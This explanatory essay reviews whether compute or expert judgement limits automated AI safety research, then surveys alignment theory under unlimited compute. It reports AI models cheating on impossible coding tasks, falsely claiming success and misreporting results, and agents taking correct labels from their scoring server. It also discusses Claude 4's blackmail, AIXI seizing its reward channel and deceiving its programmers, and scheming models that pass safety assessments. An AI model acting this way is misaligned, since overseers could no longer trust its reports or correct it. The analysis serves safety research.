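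Compute can also limit this research, even when success can be measured. Wen and colleagues could measure success on Claude Sonnet 4, but the method they tried still failed. They needed more attempts at production scale, which takes much more compute than training a small model. The week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model gave each of the twelve agents eight H100s. At September 2026 prices, those chips would rent for about $53,000, while inference at $4 per agent per hour would cost about $8,000, making chips the main expense again.

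Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. A team can test hundreds of ideas in 48 hours when each takes 30 minutes to train, but very few if each needs several days of observation. A failure that nobody has noticed yet has no benchmark, so adding agents would not help until someone discovers it.

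## Judging research and dividing compute

AI agents can already write papers faster than experienced people can read them. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial coding agents produce 117 computer science papers, from choosing an idea to writing up the results, at an average cost of about $9 each. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic used for experienced researchers, an hour of reviewing costs as much as producing 16 such papers. Someone had to read the papers to determine that none of the 117 was good enough for a leading conference.

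### The case for undetected errors

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that research of this kind could lead a company to release a dangerous model that it believes is safe. The argument assumes that the agents aren't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), so it doesn't depend on sabotage.

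In the paper's scenario, a company's human researchers and its current model study the next model. They combine their results into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys that model and uses it to help assess its successor. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect all the later ones.

Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of internal activations, and then decide how much these reveal about what the model would do. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise task, because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

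Separate pieces of evidence can also share the same error. Agents built from one model have the same training data and habits, and their papers often use the same methods. For example, suppose that a safe model always passes a certain kind of test, a scheming model passes half the time, and the odds of scheming are even to begin with. After ten independent passes, the probability of scheming is:

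1/(1 + 2^10) = 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption about how models behave. It has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model passes every test. The probability becomes:

(0.1 + 0.9/2^10)/(1 + 0.1 + 0.9/2^10) = 9%

Ten more studies based on the same assumption would leave the figure at 9%, while a single study that proved the assumption right would lower it to 0.1%. An assessor who doesn't know that the studies share an assumption will be far too confident, even if each study is otherwise sound.

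Rewarding agents for work that reviewers approve can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers contain an error and reviewers catch 180 of them. If the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, only 20 of the next 1,000 papers contain an error, but reviewers find none of these and may conclude that there are no errors.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal the test's purpose to the model it is testing. A reviewer used to human work might not think to check for that.

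Most sciences correct their mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, researchers could discover their mistake by releasing a misaligned system, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

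The weakest part of the argument is its evidence on how often errors would get past reviewers. The paper cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But the developers detected those cases, so the rates don't measure how often errors go unnoticed. Human researchers also share assumptions and overlook flaws. The paper claims the problem will probably be worse with agents, but doesn't estimate by how much.

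### Research that a program can grade

A good reply is that much useful safety research doesn't require this kind of judgement. Some tasks are outcome-gradable, meaning a program can score success automatically and reliably. Anthropic's agents did well on two sets of such tasks: learning from a weak teacher and reducing ten known alignment failures. A training method that makes a model harder to jailbreak is useful even if nobody understands how the agent thought of it.

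Work that can be graded by its outcome can also improve evaluation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team plant errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with an agent's help. Because the planted errors are known, researchers can compare review methods and learn which kinds of error go unnoticed. Researchers could also test agents on problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended.

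Some checks of research need little judgement. Zhang and colleagues compared the 117 papers with the code and logs behind them and found mismatched results or settings in 77% of the papers by Kimi Code, 31% of those by Claude Code and 5% of those by Codex. A program could do much of this checking, which would give human reviewers more time for harder questions.

Bowkis and colleagues respond that tasks that look gradable often require judgement calls. An agent that searches for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a setting that might provoke them and interpret what happened. Training an agent to predict the results of honesty tests helps only if those tests measure honesty.

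The reply seems right about most work on current models, because people can often recognise misbehaviour and these models' mistakes are rarely catastrophic. It is less convincing for the final assessment of a model more capable than its assessors. Someone has to decide how to interpret the scores as a whole, and no program can grade that decision before the release.

### How well models judge research proposals

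If models could judge research as well as experts do, compute could ease the shortage of reviewers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of this ability by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions about safety problems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

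| Comparisons included | Agreement between researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final benchmark | 77% |

In each of the final benchmark's 92 pairs, a strongly confident researcher rated the two projects at least two points apart. Without this filtering, researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion didn't raise the overall rate. The 77% therefore describes unusually clear cases. It measures agreement rather than success, because nobody carried out the proposed projects.

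The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Luck could explain the top score. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so if all 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's score wasn't just luck. It rose from 48% to 60% as the model did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the test where the model rated one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance.

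Two flaws explain part of the poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. A developer could probably correct these flaws, so a low score now doesn't show that models will always be poor judges.

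A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not discuss the proposals with anyone. More time might improve both scores, but the existing ratings already took about 90 hours of researchers' time, roughly one hour for each pair in the final benchmark.

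A judge that picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time is somewhat useful. Suppose a team has 16 proposals and uses four rounds of pairwise comparisons to pick one. The best proposal wins 6% of the time if the judge guesses, 13% if the judge is right in 60% of comparisons, and 35% if it is right in 77%. Even at 77%, the team would usually fund a proposal that wasn't the best.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested the related skill of choosing what to work on. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on papers published up to 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers that people published in the same fields in 2026. The models often proposed the same tasks and general methods as the human papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts rated the models' proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. Proposals that resembled no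 human paper did worst, which suggests that people had mostly passed over those ideas for good reason.

### Why AI reviewers overrate AI papers

Finished papers provide more evidence than proposals, but AI reviewers can still misjudge them. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic reviewer that reads only the paper. It gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the score of a typical human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

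To check the reviewer, Zhang and colleagues ran it on 100 papers that ICLR had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. By their reading of its reviews, it favoured accepting 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so among the papers the reviewer favours, the share that ICLR would accept is:

(0.32 × 0.76)/(0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) = 41%

Using the automatic reviewer as a filter would therefore raise the share of acceptable papers only from 32% to 41%. AI reviewers that could also inspect the code and logs scored papers 0.42 to 0.86 points lower, depending on which agent had written them. But they still gave more credit than human reviewers would for honestly reporting a negative result.

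### When better chips don't help

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents were short of computing power. Codex repeated its work on eight topics, with three papers per topic, using Nvidia H100s instead of the weaker A6000. The average score from the AI reviewers with access to the code fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

If the scores varied about as much as Codex's scores from the other reviewer, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.25 between two sets of 24 papers, so the result doesn't show that better chips made the research worse. The comparison covers only one agent, and the paper lists the hardware as a single H100 in one place and eight in another. The comparison is some evidence that computing power wasn't the main problem, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much chips matter in general.

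A plausible explanation is that Codex didn't plan enough experiments to make much use of faster chips. It planned fewer than six per paper, compared with more than ten for the other agents, and often described its work as a pilot study.

An experiment with harder research questions supports the same conclusion. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Among other things, Kirgis and colleagues blamed the agents' poor judgement of what was worth publishing, failure to abandon bad approaches and weak sense of the available resources.

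*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Compute as research labour

Compute could become the main limit again if agents get better at judging research. The amount of work a safety team can do has so far depended mostly on how many people it employs, but if agents do the research, it will depend on how much compute the company gives the team.

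Suppose safety researchers make up 10% of a company's research staff but use 2% of its research compute. While people do the research, safety gets 10% of the labour. Once agents do almost all of it, safety's share of the labour falls to about 2%, unless the company changes how it divides compute. Agents also run on the same scarce chips as their experiments, so each extra agent leaves less compute for testing ideas.

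OpenAI made the best-known promise about this division in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team and said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to 20%.

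OpenAI later told US senators that the commitment covered safety work across the company and had never been meant for a single team. That reading makes the promise much easier to keep, because many activities could count as safety work, including training a commercial chatbot to follow instructions. Outsiders can't check the share without knowing which activities the company counts.

The promised compute would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total, since the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's stock of chips had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three. A useful disclosure would therefore give the current amount of compute for safety research, the current total and the definition of safety. AI companies rarely publish these figures.

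Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists too little compute, time or data among the ways automation could fail. These failures could happen even with honest agents and good evaluations. A company might have agents capable of solving the problem but use most of its chips to build the next model, or release that model before the agents have finished. The agents might also lack enough examples of good alignment research to learn from. More compute would directly fix only the shortage of chips.

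### How many agents one supervisor can direct

The people MATS Research interviewed had the impression that experienced supervisors are a major bottleneck. The poor results on research judgement support this, because they suggest that agents can't yet take over the supervisors' role.

Automation might also slow the training of new supervisors. Junior researchers learn judgement partly by running experiments and seeing which ones fail, and agents are taking over much of that work. But a junior researcher with a team of agents could see the results of many more experiments in a year.

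Whether compute or supervision costs more depends on how many agents one person can direct. In Anthropic's second experiment, an agent and the chip for its experiments would have cost about $8.60 an hour at September 2026 rental prices. If a researcher who costs $150 an hour can properly supervise five such agents, the compute costs $43 an hour. The two costs are equal at about 17 agents, and with 100 agents the compute costs $860 an hour.

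One person may already be able to supervise many agents on research with a reliable automatic score, since the agents need little attention between the design of the evaluation and the final checks. More compute for such a project is likely to produce more useful results. In open-ended research, agents still pursue weak ideas and sometimes misreport their results, so one person may struggle to supervise even five. More compute would then mostly add to the backlog of papers that need a competent reader.

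## What unlimited compute would leave unsolved

Long before AI agents could run experiments, some theorists looked for safety problems that no amount of compute would solve. They assumed they had unlimited compute and asked what they still wouldn't know how to do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, built its research on the question of what unlimited compute would leave unsolved. In 2015 MIRI said it looked for problems people could not solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example if an AI had enormous computing power and a very simple goal. It then kept the problems that mathematicians could already work on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely delegate to a machine. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, explains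 the last condition by arguing that it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is.

### Chess with unlimited compute

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but one of his arguments was wrong. He accepted that gears could carry out a calculation, because each step follows necessarily from the last, but he thought no machine could play chess, because no position determines either player's next move.

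In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly:

1. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends.
2. It marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss.
3. It works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the move that is best for them.

This answers Poe, because the program doesn't need to know which reply the opponent will choose. The list is finite, since a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. But nobody could run the program to completion. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are roughly 10^118 possible games of 80 turns, and a computer that examined a trillion games a second would need more than 10^98 years. Practical programs needed further ideas, such as skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, and it took 47 years for one to beat the world champion.

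In *Unbounded analysis*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a program like Shannon's an unbounded solution. Someone who can't describe such a program, even for an impossibly large computer, doesn't yet understand what work the problem requires, so more compute would not help them.

Researchers who assume unlimited compute can't run their programs to find mistakes. They may also leave out the hard part of the problem. Suppose an AI has to check that a more capable successor will keep its goals. With unlimited compute, it could simulate the successor exactly, but only if it were larger than the successor. This solution therefore doesn't show how to trust a system more capable than oneself. Yudkowsky considers it a warning sign when a paper of this kind is very easy to write.

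### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, does for reward-seeking agents what Shannon's program did for chess. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations. A program of length l bits starts with a weight of:

2^(−l)

AIXI gives shorter programs more weight and discards any program that contradicts its observations. It then calculates how much reward each possible plan would bring under each remaining program, and takes the action with the highest weighted average reward.

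Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If the shorter program rewards pressing the left of two buttons and the longer one rewards pressing the right, AIXI presses the left.

There is no good way to give AIXI a goal other than reward. If a person pressed a reward button whenever AIXI made a diamond, AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the button. According to Soares and Fallenstein, punishing such attempts would only encourage the agent to deceive its programmers until it could succeed. Yudkowsky regards AIXI as a turning point for alignment theory because its exact definition made this flaw impossible to explain away.

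A designer could try to specify the diamonds directly. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) poses this as a problem that remains open even with vast computing power. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. But AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and it uses only their outputs. To count diamonds, the designer would need a method for locating carbon atoms inside each program. The method would also have to keep working after the agent replaced a model made of atoms with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem.

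AIXI also cannot properly represent itself as part of the world. It is like a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. It cannot consider that dropping an anvil on its hardware would stop it from thinking. Its hypotheses include only worlds that a computer can at least approximate step by step, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains another AIXI.

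Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the most direct repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. They proved that in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it, some sequences of actions prevent the agent from ever becoming reliably confident that the next observation will match. However, these sequences are chosen to make the agent fail, and a real agent of this kind might never produce them. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 also restores learning in deterministic environments.

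Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about a version that uses a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that lets the agent consider worlds containing agents like itself. Theorists have made progress on this problem, but the new agent still requires unlimited compute.

### Priors that mislead

AIXI's starting weights, its prior, depend on the programming language used to measure program length. In the example with two buttons, a language that shortened the second program from 13 bits to 3 would give it 128 times the weight of the first, and AIXI would press the other button. More observations usually correct a bad prior, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that some languages produce a "dogmatic" one. With such a prior, an agent might start out almost certain that departing from one routine would end all future rewards. It would then never depart from the routine, so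 it would never find out that it was wrong.

In 2016, Paul Christiano raised a stranger worry about predictors that use the universal prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in one of them. They might realise that someone elsewhere makes decisions using this prior, and make their universe's output match that person's observations until an important prediction, which they would then distort. Because their program would have matched every earlier observation, none would count as evidence against it. Theorists disagree about whether such programs would have much weight, and no real system could run them. If the worry is justified, more compute makes the problem worse, because it brings a predictor closer to taking these programs into account.

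### Eliciting latent knowledge

Nobody will build AIXI, but a related problem could arise in ordinary neural networks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they rate highest.

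Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the reassuring picture that follows, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computations. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to use those computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" But the developers can label the reporter's training examples correctly only when they can tell what happened.

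Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts the information in the predictor into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What a person would believe | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
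| A thief takes the diamond in full view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering with the camera | The diamond is there | No | Yes |

Only the first two kinds of case can appear in the training data with reliable labels, and both reporters answer them perfectly, so a million more labels of the same kind would not show which reporter is which. Labelling mistakes favour the wrong reporter. If people mislabel 1% of 10,000 examples because the video was misleading, the direct translator matches 99% of the labels and the human simulator matches all of them. More labels with the same error rate would only add evidence for the simulator.

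Christiano and colleagues look for better training strategies through a game in which one player proposes a strategy and the other describes a situation where it would fail. One such strategy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter trained on these labels could still match them by simulating a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to people.

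AI assistants could help people learn that physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this could take far more compute than training the predictor did. Similarly, a model that explains why a protein folds in a certain way may take more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape. Unlimited compute would remove this objection, but people would still need a way to recognise the right translation, because the model of the world that predicts best may have no part that obviously corresponds to a diamond.

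Another approach is to reward a property that honest answers should have. An honest reporter's answers depend on the predictor's internal state, so training could favour answers that vary with that state. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, describes how this could fail. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers that a person would find plausible.

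These failures are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and a strategy that fails in an imagined worst case may work in practice. But something similar does happen on a small scale when activation oracles answer from text they have reconstructed.

### The limits of methods already in use

MIRI started from the properties an ideal agent should have. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, has suggested a role for theory that stays closer to current methods. Theorists would work out how a method behaves with enough compute and data, and experimenters would check whether the theory's assumptions hold, for example, that training has converged.

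A theorist studying deliberative alignment, for example, would ask whether the model that scores best in training has learned the safety rules or shortcuts that give the same answers. One studying sparse autoencoders would ask which behaviours depend on the part of the activations that the autoencoders never reconstruct. This kind of theory is easier to test than AIXI because people can run the methods and compare the results with the predictions.

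The most ambitious example is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which would predict events without pursuing goals of its own and could be used to block another AI's dangerous actions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues claimed that the system's predictions would converge on the correct ones as compute increased.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the target more carefully, as the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset. The dataset would treat most text as evidence of what someone said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset records only that the claim appeared there, and the system has to estimate whether it is true. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so the system should have no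 reason to steer events.

A "correct" prediction in this sense can still be wrong about the world. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and the prior treats every possible bias as equally likely. The posterior probability of heads on the next toss is:

(7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 67%

More compute brings the system's estimate closer to 67%, but moving it toward 50% would require more coin tosses. Estimating the risk of a rare kind of catastrophe would likewise require more data, which nobody wants to collect by trial and error.

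The convergence is also an assumption of the argument, not something that Bengio and colleagues prove, and they leave the effects of limited compute to future work. They do prove a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them.

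Some older problems would remain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because a predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words. They also exclude the possibility that someone designs the prior or selects the data to make the posterior itself harmful.

Sometimes there is no single correct prediction because the prediction itself affects the outcome. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely a startup is to succeed. If investors read the answer, a forecast of 10% might scare them off and so prove accurate, while a forecast of 90% might attract enough money to prove accurate too. A system with unlimited compute would find both forecasts but have no basis for preferring one, and if it were free to choose, its choice would influence whether the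 startup succeeds.

Bengio and colleagues would leave this choice to separate code that follows rules people can audit. Heitzig would have the system report a range fixed by a mathematical rule. In a worked version of the startup example, one such rule gives a range of 10% to 90%, which avoids the choice but doesn't tell the founder much.

### Whether ideal systems predict real ones

Commenters on MIRI's 2015 explanation doubted that researchers could learn much about real AI from its method. One argued that machine learning is a field of approximations, where the best solutions come from experiments and are too complex to analyse formally. Another argued that assuming unlimited compute directs attention to the wrong problems. In this argument, finding diamonds in AIXI's model of the world looks so hard because AIXI can use a single, completely detailed model. A system with limited compute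 would switch between rough and detailed models, and would build the detailed ones to serve goals it already had in the rough ones.

Nate Soares, who wrote the explanation, replied that MIRI was not looking for exact solutions. The expert systems of the 1970s relied on many improvised rules, and their designers could have said that nothing simpler was possible. Then Judea Pearl and others developed a general theory of reasoning with probabilities, which replaced a whole class of those rules. The first commenter answered that in most fields expert systems had lasted for decades until neural networks replaced them.

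The commenter seems to have been right about how AI would become capable. Language models can discuss diamonds at every level from jewellery to quantum physics, and their developers didn't first need a theory of world models. But this success doesn't show how to make a system pursue diamonds, or report honestly on them, when people can't check what it does or says.

Yudkowsky also argues that systems may come to resemble the ideal as they improve. Early chess programs had quirks that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones simply seem to play good moves. AI safety research offers some support for this. AIXI would seize its reward channel, and the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment extracted correct labels from the server that scored them. Researchers could have predicted this kind of failure from the theory, though not the exact method. The theory would not have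 helped them predict Claude 4's blackmail, which Anthropic's researchers traced mainly to a gap in the safety training data.

Limited compute can also cause failures that an unbounded analysis misses. MIRI's agenda partly allowed for this by including logical uncertainty, which arises when someone knows exactly how a machine works but can't calculate what it will do. A reader of the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* went further and argued that safety theory has to develop alongside working systems, because even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The history of debate supports this argument, because early experiments revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, which the original theorem had not.
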